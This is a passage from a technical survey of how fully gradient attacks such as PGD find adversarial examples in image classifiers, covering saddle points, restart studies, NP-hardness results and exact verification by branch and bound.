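Attacks also run for few steps, so a guarantee about the limit of infinitely many steps is of little use for them. On x₁² − x₂², with gradient steps of size 1/4 and x₂ starting uniformly between −1 and 1, the search fails to leave the saddle within seven steps from about 6% of starts. With 20 steps the share is 0.03%. The long delays in Du and colleagues' construction require many saddles in a row, and every local minimum there lies outside the region where the search may start. An attack with a random start can begin anywhere in the allowed set, so every maximum it could reach lies inside its starting region. Du and colleagues leave that case open, although they expect a similar construction to work.

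Wang, Ma and colleagues measured the stationarity gap for ten-step PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget ε of 8/255 and a step size of ε/4. For 20 randomly chosen images, the gap fell steadily towards zero, while the loss levelled off at very different values. When they grouped the test images by gap, the groups with smaller gaps had higher losses and lower accuracy. So the attack approaches first-order stationary points, and it gets stronger as it gets closer to one.

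These values can mislead because the gap shrinks with the gradient. On an overconfident network, it can be almost zero at the original image, before the search has made any progress. Dividing the gap by ε‖g‖₁ would remove this effect, giving 1 at the original image and 0 at a stationary point, provided the computed gradient is neither zero nor wrong.

During training, many searches stopped well short of stationarity. Late in Wang, Ma and colleagues' standard training, fewer than 30% of the ten-step examples had a gap below 0.1. For the rest, the linear approximation still predicted a gain of more than 0.1 in the loss, so those searches had not settled at a saddle or any other stationary point. They may have needed more steps or shorter ones. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) treats a large remaining gap as a sign of a rugged loss. It argues that, for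 a single pixel, enough steps in one direction would have reached the edge and closed the gap, so the gradient must have changed sign on the way.

The gap cannot distinguish a saddle from a local maximum, because it uses only first derivatives. A direct test would fix the pixels that the gradient pushes against their limits and look for positive curvature of the loss among the rest. This does not require the full Hessian, because automatic differentiation can multiply the Hessian by any chosen direction with little more computation than a gradient takes. On a ReLU network, the test would also have to compare gradients at points a short distance apart, to detect the bends between linear regions.

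Chiang and colleagues' random step sizes would break a cycle like the one on xy, so their results give indirect evidence about how often such cycles make attacks fail. Random step sizes barely helped longer runs on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, so cycles probably explain few of the failed attacks there. The gain lasted longer on MNIST, where saddles may explain more of the failures, but escaping poor local maxima would produce the same gain.

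## Local maxima: are the ones found nearly the best?

A search that gets past saddle points and takes enough steps ends near a local maximum. A much higher one may exist elsewhere in the allowed set, and examining the point itself can't show whether it does. To investigate, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from a very large number of starting points and concluded that the maxima it finds are about as good as any that gradient-based methods can find.

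### The 100,000-restart study

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports an experiment on five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, PGD started from 100,000 random points in the infinity-norm box around it, and each run continued until the loss stopped rising. The experiment compared ordinarily trained networks with adversarially trained ones. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks, as adversarial training is meant to ensure.

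The runs ended at different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between the changes were close to 90°. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss was highest at the ends and clearly lower in the middle, but still well above the loss at a random point. Some of the changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation there could not have led to them.

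The right angles show that the runs found different changes, not slight variations of a single one. They aren't very remarkable, though, because if two changes each move all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image up or down at random, the angle between them is typically within about one degree of 90°.

### A universal first-order attack

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from every starting point they tried, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. If that is right, a network trained to resist PGD should resist all such attacks. For this reason, they call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

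*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* compares resistance to every gradient attack with security in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it. Nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, so such resistance would cover most of what attackers can do in practice. The paper allows that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, and claims only that gradient-based methods seem unlikely to find them.

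### What 100,000 starts can rule out

Each local maximum has a basin, the set of starting points from which the search climbs to it. The chance that a random restart finds a given maximum is proportional to the volume of its basin, so the clustering describes the maxima with large basins. If none of 100,000 runs reaches a better maximum, then with 95% confidence fewer than about one start in 33,000 leads to one. This bound is very useful to an attacker who plans to use more random restarts. It is very weak evidence about whether better maxima exist, because in high dimensions a basin can be wide in every direction and still fill almost none of the search space.

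Suppose a search reaches a certain peak only if every pixel value starts in a particular half of its range. With 3,072 pixel values, the peak's basin fills 1/2³⁰⁷² of the box, so about one start in 10⁹²⁵ reaches it. Even if each pixel value could start anywhere in 99% of its range, only one start in 26 trillion would reach the peak. The 100,000 restarts would reliably find such a peak only if no more than 15 pixel values had to start in a particular half of their range and the rest could start anywhere.

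Poor maxima could produce the same clustering, as an invented loss shows. The change δ to each pixel value is measured as a fraction of the budget, from −1 to 1. Each pixel value contributes 2δ to the loss if δ is positive and −δ if it is negative, and the loss is the average contribution. Following the gradient moves a positive δ to 1, where it contributes 2, and a negative δ to −1, where it contributes 1. From a random start, about half the pixel values end at each edge, so the final loss is about 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.009, although the highest possible loss is 2. Practically all of 100,000 runs would end between 1.46 and 1.54. Any two of the maxima they reached would lie at nearly right angles, with a lower loss between them.

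The best point has a loss of 2, and PGD reaches it only if every pixel value starts above zero. The losses PGD reaches cluster narrowly because the loss averages over thousands of pixel values, and they would cluster just as narrowly if the best point had a higher loss. Longer steps or momentum would not help, because each pixel value's gradient always points to the same edge. An attack that tried moving one pixel value at a time from the lower edge to the upper would find the best point in at most 3,072 trials.

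Real networks combine pixels in more complicated ways. The invented loss also differs measurably from theirs, since its value halfway between two maxima is no higher than at a random point. The example shows only that clustering can occur even when much better maxima exist, and leaves open whether real networks have such maxima.

### Similar losses, different answers

Even a search that reaches nearly the highest loss can fail, because a higher loss does not always mean a lower margin. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mismatch worsens as the number of classes grows. In a ten-class version of the paper's example, the classifier is still right at a loss of 2.21, when it gives the correct class a probability of 11% and no other class more than 10%. It is wrong at a loss of only 0.71, when it gives the correct class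 49% and one other class 51%.

With ten classes, a loss below log 2, or 0.69, guarantees a correct answer, because the correct class has more than half the probability. A loss above log 10, or 2.30, guarantees a mistake, because the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability and some other class must have more. Between these values, the loss alone does not determine whether the answer is correct. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the uncertain range extends up to 6.91. If the final losses for an image cluster between 0.6 and 0.8, a difference that looks negligible in a histogram may decide whether the attack succeeds.

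Robey and colleagues' remedy works much like the multi-targeted attack, and it matched AutoAttack on robust CIFAR-10 networks. It removes the conflict between raising the loss and changing the network's answer, but a run that stops at a poor local maximum can still miss an adversarial example.

### Testing the conjecture with other attacks

All the restarts used PGD with the same loss, so they are not independent evidence about what other methods would find. Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD, which also uses only gradients, on four networks, including two of Mądry and colleagues' own. It reached higher losses than PGD did with any fixed step size they tried. Fixed-step runs therefore settle below the highest loss that gradient-based search can reach.

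Mądry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 45.8% for their CIFAR-10 network under 20-step PGD, and AutoAttack later reduced it to 44.04%. The two measurements may not be of exactly the same network, since accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3% in one and 87.14% in the other, and Croce and Hein give the earlier robust accuracy as 47.04%. Whichever earlier figure is used, several years of better attacks lowered robust accuracy by only two or three percentage points. For this network the conjecture has held up well, at least against the attacks tried so far.

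On MNIST, however, the gradient-free Square Attack was stronger than both versions of Auto-PGD on eight of the nine networks that Croce and Hein tested, including Mądry and colleagues' own, and tied with the better version on the ninth. So on this dataset, the networks were less resistant to attacks in general than their resistance to gradient attacks suggested. Gradient attacks with better starting points later did slightly better than Square Attack on Mądry and colleagues' network, so PGD had also missed adversarial examples that gradient attacks could find.

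The conjecture also has little bearing on networks trained in other ways. Against the defence with a modified training loss, Auto-PGD found adversarial examples for few images with cross-entropy but for all of them with a logit-based loss, so the network resisted one first-order attack without resisting them all. Even on networks trained for robustness, PGD's success rate falls sharply when the nearest adversarial example lies close to the limit of the budget, according to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017).

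### Proofs for networks with random weights

Theorists have proved that gradient ascent finds adversarial examples for networks with random weights, such as untrained networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer and a single output, whose sign gives the predicted class. For a typical input of length √d, the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, while the curvature is at most of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

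For d = 3,072 that curvature is about 0.018. Suppose the output, the length of the gradient and the constants in the theorem are all 1. A step of length 1.1 against the gradient should lower the output to −0.1. Curvature can change this by at most half of 0.018 × 1.1², or 0.011, so the sign still flips. The input has length 55, so the step changes it by only 2%. Over such distances the network is nearly linear, and the search cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum.

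*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. If the number of layers instead grows as a power of d, the output of a random network can be almost constant, in which case there are no adversarial examples to find. The proof also requires extremely wide layers. With its unspecified constant set to 1, the stated condition would require more than 10⁷⁸⁰ units per layer even with a single hidden layer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a broader class of activation functions.

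These proofs concern one step, while *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) analyses the whole search, again for random networks with one hidden layer. The attack maximises the squared difference between output and label within a 2-norm budget, using the raw gradient instead of its sign. If the budget and the step size η are small enough, then with high probability the search comes close to a local maximum within O(1/η²) steps.

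The proof shows that the gradient never becomes small inside the ball, so the search must reach the surface. Every stationary point on the surface is a maximum or a minimum, and a search that starts at a random point inside the ball stays away from the minima. For an even smaller budget, the gradient points in almost the same direction throughout the ball, so the surface has only one local maximum, which is the highest point in the allowed set.

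The theorem requires the number of hidden units to grow at least as d to the power 2.5. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 500 million units, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also assumes that the network's output stays a minimum distance from the label everywhere in the ball. This is reasonable before training, when the outputs are random, but an attack on a trained network usually starts from an image that the network classifies correctly. The output there can be close to the label, which can make the gradient of the squared difference close to zero.

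Deng and colleagues also experimented with a larger network on MNIST. They started searches near the points with the lowest loss, the worst place for an attacker to start. After a few rounds of adversarial training, the searches still climbed away easily, but after many rounds they took much longer. Training also makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, and none of these proofs covers that case. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

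### How training changes the landscape

An ordinarily trained network is not linear enough for one step to find most of its adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 before and after 20 further rounds of training on adversarial examples from DeepFool. The table shows the network's accuracy at a budget of 4/255.

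| Network | One gradient step | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Nearly every image has an adversarial example on the original network, but a single gradient step leaves accuracy at 38.0%. After fine-tuning, one step lowers accuracy almost as much as twenty, because fine-tuning greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this curvature by comparing gradients at points a short distance apart, because the logits of a ReLU network are linear within each small region.

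Less curvature can also move adversarial examples further away. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 to fool the network and its gradient has length 1. If the loss is linear, the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 1. If the loss curves upwards along the gradient with a second derivative of 4, the distance is 0.5. So a less curved loss can make a network more robust, even if the remaining adversarial examples become easier to find.

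To check that low curvature was not just a side effect, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. A wide ResNet trained this way kept 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.8% after adversarial training. Gradient masking can also produce a small gap between weak and strong attacks, but AutoAttack, which does not rely on a single loss or on gradients alone, later lowered the 41.4% only to 38.5%.

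Later measurements are consistent with this. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robust training reduced a normalised measure of curvature more than a thousandfold. But the attack used in training must be strong enough to have this effect. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures how far the loss departs from its linear approximation within the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the departure was of order 10 for networks trained with one or two steps of PGD and of order 0.1 for those trained with four or more.

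Training with single-step attacks can create poor local maxima. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes networks on which maxima very close to the original image misdirect the fast gradient sign step. Tramèr and colleagues added a random step to the attack to escape such maxima. *Make Some Noise* argues that enough noise during training prevents them from forming.

A nearly linear loss should have one main peak, which seems to conflict with the widely separated maxima in the restart study. One possible explanation is that many pixels hardly affect the loss. If two runs change the most important tenth of the pixels in the same way and move each of the others to a random edge of its allowed range, the angle between their changes is still about 84°, and their losses could be almost the same. However, Mądry and colleagues found lower loss between maxima, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

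The landscape over the weights changes in the opposite way. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) that larger budgets make it sharper and its gradients more erratic. The worst permitted input can jump when the weights change slightly. In their one-weight example, the loss is log(1 + exp(θx)) and the original input is 1. With a budget of 0.6, the worst input is 0.4 when θ is just below zero and 1.6 when it is just above, so the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. This makes training harder, but an attack keeps the weights fixed, so the jump doesn't affect it.

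### Reading robustness from loss curves

If training makes the search this regular, an evaluator might hope to judge a network from the path of the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. It compared two copies of a small convolutional network, one adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. For each network, it recorded one 20-step PGD run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images.

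The two networks' average loss curves, recorded at a budget of 0.1, were nearly the same and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies at that budget were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%, but at a budget of 0.2 they were 8.35% and 68.24%. The comparison therefore shows that a loss curve at one budget can't be used to predict robustness at another. The paper concludes more broadly that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a network is, but the comparison does not show that two networks with the same curve can differ greatly in robustness at the same budget.

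The error rate could differ even when the average loss is the same, because the average doesn't show how the loss is distributed over the images. If the average is 0.4, the loss could be 0.4 on every image, in which case all the answers are right. It could also be 2.5 on 16% of the images and zero on the others, in which case 16% of the answers are wrong.

The stability of the gradient was also a poor guide to robustness. Early in the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 on the network trained with the smaller budget and 0.198 on the other, which was nevertheless more robust at both budgets. The number of steps before the first mistake separated the networks best, as expected, because the share of images with no mistake at any step is the robust accuracy for that run. The study covers one small network design and one dataset, and it did not use AutoAttack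 to check the robust accuracies.

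## How much gradient attacks miss: hardness results and exact search

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no fast algorithm can decide for every network whether an adversarial example exists. But exact search can often decide this for a particular network and image, and comparing its results with those of gradient attacks shows how much the attacks miss.

### What no fast algorithm can do in every case

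In complexity theory, an algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Here the input is a written description of the function, the allowed set and the required precision, and its length is the number of digits in that description.

Even reaching a first-order stationary point can be hard by this standard. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, study smooth functions on a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box, where a list of arithmetic operations computes the function and its gradient. They proved that finding a point that is stationary to within a stated precision is complete for the problem class PPAD ∩ PLS, even on a square, where the search has only two variables.

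Every problem in this class has a solution that is easy to check, and two separate arguments guarantee that it exists. The PLS argument is that a walk among finitely many points must end if every step leads to a lower point. The PPAD argument is that in a huge maze where each junction has at most one way in and one way out, a path with a beginning must also have an end. Following the walk or the path can take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

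Projected gradient descent fits both descriptions. With short enough steps, it always moves downhill. Each step also maps the region continuously into itself, and any such map leaves at least one point unmoved. "Complete" means that every problem in the class can be converted into a search for a stationary point, so a fast method for finding stationary points would solve them all quickly.

The result depends on extremely fine precision. The usual bound on the number of gradient steps grows as 1/τ², where τ is the largest gradient still accepted as zero. Each further decimal digit of precision makes the input only one digit longer but multiplies the bound by 100, so 30 more digits multiply it by 10⁶⁰. An attacker doesn't need that much precision, and Fearnley and colleagues point out that gradient descent is fast in any number of dimensions when the precision is only moderate.

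Checking whether a stationary point is also second-order stationary is hard for a different reason. Suppose a search for a minimum of f = x₁² + x₂² − 3x₁x₂ on the unit square stops at the corner (0, 0), where the gradient is zero. Raising either variable alone raises f, but raising both by t changes f by −t². With n variables at their limits and zero gradient, lowering f may require moving one particular combination of variables, and there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. With many linear constraints, this check is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many puzzles and planning problems for which no fast method is known.

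### A logic puzzle inside a network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example is NP-complete when the limits on the inputs and outputs are linear. This means the problem is NP-hard, but a "yes" is easy to confirm. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof that Guy Katz had published with other colleagues.

The idea is to build a logic puzzle into the weights. The puzzle has v variables, each true or false, and c clauses, each of which lists three conditions and requires at least one to hold. An example is "a is true, b is true or d is false". Deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause is a standard NP-complete problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks that encode such puzzles with one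 hidden layer of c + 2v units. The following design has that size:

- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- Each clause gets one unit, which outputs 1 if an assignment breaks the clause and 0 otherwise. For the example, the unit computes ReLU(d − a − b).
- Each variable x gets two units, which together compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

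The margin is the sum of all these outputs minus ½. An assignment that satisfies every clause has a margin of −½. If no such assignment exists, the margin is at least ½ everywhere, because rounding each input to 0 or 1 must break some clause, and undoing the rounding lowers that clause's output by no more than it adds in penalties. The original input is 0.5 for every variable and the budget is 0.5, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

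A gradient attack does badly on such a network. If it reaches an assignment that breaks a single clause, changing one variable in that clause lowers the clause's output exactly as fast as it raises the penalty, so the margin does not fall until the variable passes the halfway point. The search stalls even if fully changing that variable would solve the puzzle.

Even approximating the smallest adversarial change is hard. Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that, unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest change in the 1-norm for a ReLU network with n units. For 10,000 units, the factor is about 9.

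These theorems do not show that the networks people train are hard to attack. They imply that every fast algorithm fails on some instances of the problem, and the proofs construct such instances by encoding puzzles in a network's weights. Ordinary training does not aim to produce weights like these. PGD typically fools an undefended ImageNet network within three steps, and a single step is provably enough for certain networks with random weights.

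The problem is also harder for verifiers than for attackers. An attacker needs to find only one adversarial example, and there may be many, whereas a verifier has to rule out all of them. Hardness should therefore matter most on images that are robust or nearly so, though how often gradient attacks fail on those images has to be measured.

### Splitting on one unit

Exact search relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear once the state of every unit is known. A unit with input z and output y is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. The program first computes bounds l and u on z over the whole allowed set. If l is at least 0, the unit is always active, and if u is at most 0, it is always inactive. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* calls such units stable and describes every other unit with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

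y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and a = 1 forces y to equal z. Together with the linear layers and the limits on the pixels, these conditions turn the attack into a mixed-integer program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. With k unstable units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of states. Branch and bound avoids trying them all by discarding groups of combinations at once.

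Take an attack on two pixels, whose changes d₁ and d₂ range from −1 to 1 as fractions of the budget. Suppose the margin is

1 − 0.3d₁ + 0.4d₂ − ReLU(d₁ + d₂ − 0.5).

The unit is inactive at the original image, so following the gradient raises d₁ and lowers d₂. The search stops at (1, −1) with a margin of 0.3, so the image looks robust.

For the exact search, z = d₁ + d₂ − 0.5 ranges from −2.5 to 1.5, so the unit is unstable. The program first lets the variable a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem linear but also lets y rise as high as 0.375(z + 2.5), which is usually more than the real unit could output. The program then splits the problem in two.

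| State of the unit | Lowest margin | Reached at | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left open | −0.45 | (1, −1) | Nothing yet, since the real margin there is 0.3 |
| Inactive (z ≤ 0) | 0.3 | (1, −1) | No adversarial example in this half |
| Active (z ≥ 0) | −0.4 | (1, 1) | An adversarial example |

With the state left open, the program can give the unit an output of 0.75 at (1, −1), where its real output is 0, so the resulting bound is too low to prove anything. Fixing the unit as inactive removes the error and eliminates that half of the problem. Fixing it as active reveals the adversarial example that the gradient search missed. In a larger network, each half would still contain unstable units, and any half with a negative bound would need to be split again.

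Random starts would also have solved this small case, since 28% of them begin where the unit is active. The exact search does not depend on chance, and it would have proved the image robust if the bounds on both halves had been positive.

Some networks need hardly any splitting. On an MNIST network trained for certification, with a budget of 0.1, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports an average of 1.91 subproblems per image, and none for the median image. An image took 3.52 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent computing bounds for individual units. When the program computed those bounds over all valid images instead of only the allowed set, the average time rose to 58 seconds because far fewer units were provably stable.

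### Provably smallest changes

Carlini and colleagues used exact search to measure how close an attack comes to the smallest change that produces a given wrong label. Because verifiers were slow in 2017, the team trained a small MNIST network, with fewer than 100 hidden units, that still classified 97% of digits correctly. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels. Starting from each result, they used Reluplex, a complete verifier, to check repeatedly whether a smaller change could produce the same label, until they had found the smallest distance to within 0.001.

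The table covers only the searches that finished. The last column averages the gap over individual searches, so it differs from the gap between the two average distances.

| Network and norm | Finished | Attack's change | Smallest change | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, infinity norm | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, infinity norm | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
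| Adversarially trained, 1-norm | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues take these results as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that first-order attacks are close to the best possible. But the averages obscure many cases in which the smallest adversarial change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. Even a 10% gap matters when the budget is fixed. If the attack finds a change of 0.211 and the smallest is 0.193, an evaluator with a budget of 0.2 will count a vulnerable image as robust.

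The large misses occurred because gradient descent initially led away from the nearest adversarial example and ended at a worse local minimum. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards that example, gradient descent found it. Moving the image in a random direction helped little. The misses also clustered by image. For one handwritten 9, the exact answers improved on the attack by 21% to 47% across the target labels, so targeting each of the other nine classes does not give nine independent attempts.

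The same method gave the first proof that adversarial training had made a network more robust, not just harder for current attacks to fool. Over the 35 searches that finished on both the original and the adversarially trained network, the smallest change needed to fool the network rose from an average of 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. It fell in seven of the 35, by 12.8% on average. No future attack can overturn the proof, but it covers only one tiny network and ten images.

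### Images that survive half a million steps

Later programs could handle whole test sets. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* gives the first exact result for an MNIST network at a budget of 0.1. The program found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust. On every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network in the study, exact search found more adversarial examples than a strong first-order attack.

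In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) show how many adversarial examples a much heavier attack misses. They attacked several networks, using all 10,000 test images on each, with multi-targeted PGD, PGD with output-diversified starts, and AutoAttack. Both versions of PGD used 500 restarts of 1,000 steps. A verifier then tried to prove robust the images that no attack had broken. On the images it could not prove robust, they ran an ordinary mixed-integer solver and their own method, BaB-Attack, for up to an hour each.

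| Network and budget | Broken by the standard attacks | Proved robust | Undecided | Undecided images broken by the solver | Undecided images broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, MNIST, 0.3 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| B, MNIST, 0.3 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| C, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| D, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| E, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
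| F, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 undecided images. The standard attacks had already broken 13,430, so they missed at least 0.65% of the vulnerable images. The other 3,112 images remain undecided, and if all of them were vulnerable, the share missed would be 19%.

The range for Network A is much narrower because only 47 of its images were undecided. The standard attacks missed between 1.3% and 2.9% of its vulnerable images, and BaB-Attack lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy from 82.18% to 81.98%. On two other CIFAR-10 networks, both trained for certification, the verifier settled every image but one. The standard attacks missed none of the 1,071 vulnerable images on one network and at most one of 464 on the other.

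Other attacks on the input did little better on the undecided images. Square Attack, run with more queries than it gets within AutoAttack, succeeded on seven of the 3,200, and a version of AutoAttack that used more compute succeeded on two. The momentum iterative method succeeded on none, though it ran for only 20 steps.

BaB-Attack combines a top-down and a bottom-up search. The top-down search fixes the states of more and more units, preferring the combinations with the lowest bounds, and passes the small problems that remain to a mixed-integer solver. The bottom-up search starts with altered images that almost fooled the network. It fixes most units to their states in one of these images and uses the solver to find the best states for the units whose states differ between the images.

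On network B, the guided search from the top broke six images by itself and 31 when combined with the search around near misses. So many of the adversarial examples BaB-Attack found were close to where a gradient attack had stopped, in the sense that only some of the units had to change state. This does not show where the missed examples usually are, because BaB-Attack would have had more difficulty finding those further away. Its successes on network B took 167 seconds on average, compared with 2,210 for the general solver.

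Francesco Croce, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Hein combine exact and random search in *Scaling up the Randomized Gradient-free Adversarial Attack* (2020). Within each region where the network is linear, a standard convex solver can find the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. The attack solves this problem in one region after another, choosing new regions at random near the best point so far. It has no step size to tune, and it can cross a ridge in the loss that would stop a gradient search. In the paper's experiments, robust accuracy under this attack was similar to or significantly lower than under PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Since the attack visits only some of the regions, its failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

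### Adversarial examples hidden on purpose

A designer can train a network to have a known adversarial example that even a very heavy attack may miss. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers, since a verifier that reports a proof of robustness for such an input must have a bug.

They used 26 small networks of nine designs, which sorted inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers into two classes. The inputs and their labels were random. Each number was between −1 and 1, and the budget was 0.2 or 0.5. For ten inputs per network, they planted an adversarial example by moving each number in a random direction, up or down, by 98% to 100% of the budget, so each planted example lay close to a random corner of the allowed set.

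Training then combined two losses. One pushed each planted example into the wrong class, but only until the wrong logit led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the example easier to find. The other was an adversarial training loss, using up to 150 restarts of 150 PGD steps, which removed the adversarial examples that attacks could find. The network also kept training on the perturbations from the last 300 rounds for each input, since fixing one adversarial example could otherwise undo an earlier fix.

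The final test ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or five million steps per input, followed by AutoAttack. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted examples. They missed at least seven of the ten in all but four networks, and found all ten in one of those four.

On the two networks that Zhou and colleagues analysed, the planted examples lay on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the decision boundary in the infinity norm, compared with budgets of 0.5 and 0.2. The first network takes 25 numbers as input, so a cube that reaches 0.00026 in every direction would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the allowed set. The misclassified region may extend further in some directions, and a gradient could in principle guide a search towards it from outside. But the training had removed that guidance, at least for the attacks tested.

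These results prove that an adversarial example can survive PGD and AutoAttack even when they are run at a scale few evaluators could match. They do not measure how often this happens in networks not trained to hide one. Hiding the examples took considerable effort in this study. With ordinary adversarial training, which uses only the latest perturbation, no planted example stayed hidden in any of the settings compared. Without the cap on the wrong logit's lead, an average of at most 1.2 out of ten stayed hidden. The random labels also forced the networks to memorise their data, whereas a network trained on photographs can learn patterns that nearby images share.

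Verifiers also had trouble finding the hidden examples. Within 100 seconds, most tools found none on most of the designs, although one version of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, found 65% on average on the networks with sigmoid units. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs of robustness. The first two shared a software library that mishandled one kind of averaging layer, and the library's developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases.

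### What verifiers can decide in 2026

The yearly verification competition best shows what exact methods can now do. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Many of the properties concern robustness on a single image, while others concern aircraft collision avoidance, power grids or controllers. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108.

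SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, runs plain PGD and then a quick proof method that never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner. PGD's misses explain only part of that gap, because SuperSimple also took part in fewer benchmarks. It completed only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982, so splitting matters more for proving that an image is robust than for finding a counterexample.

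The 94% was measured on selected problems, so it is not a success rate for typical networks. The organisers accept problems that suit the tools and the time limits, and the proposers of some image benchmarks removed both the easiest proofs and the images that PGD could break. The larger image classifiers include residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. One network has 138 million parameters, but its benchmark has only 18 properties, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters and a perturbation budget of 1/255.

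Rounding errors complicate even a correct search. A verifier may calculate with exact numbers while the network runs in limited precision, so an input very close to the decision boundary can change class from one computer to another. In 2026 the organisers counted a counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof only if it met the input limits exactly and fooled the network in a fixed software environment. By their count, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and NeuralSAT gave 94.

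For networks trained for certification, exact search now comes close to determining robust accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases (5%) undecided, with the share ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% across networks. One of the CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of 8/255, classified 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. The verifier proved 35.49% of the test images robust and left 1.34% undecided, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%.

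## Sparse and discrete changes, where a single step is large

An attack that changes every pixel slightly can recompute the gradient many times along the way. Other attacks change only a few pixels, but by any amount, or swap one character of a text for another. Each such change is a large step, and the gradient computed before it can poorly predict the loss after it.

The cause is the error in the linear approximation. If the gradient g changes by at most K times the distance moved, then

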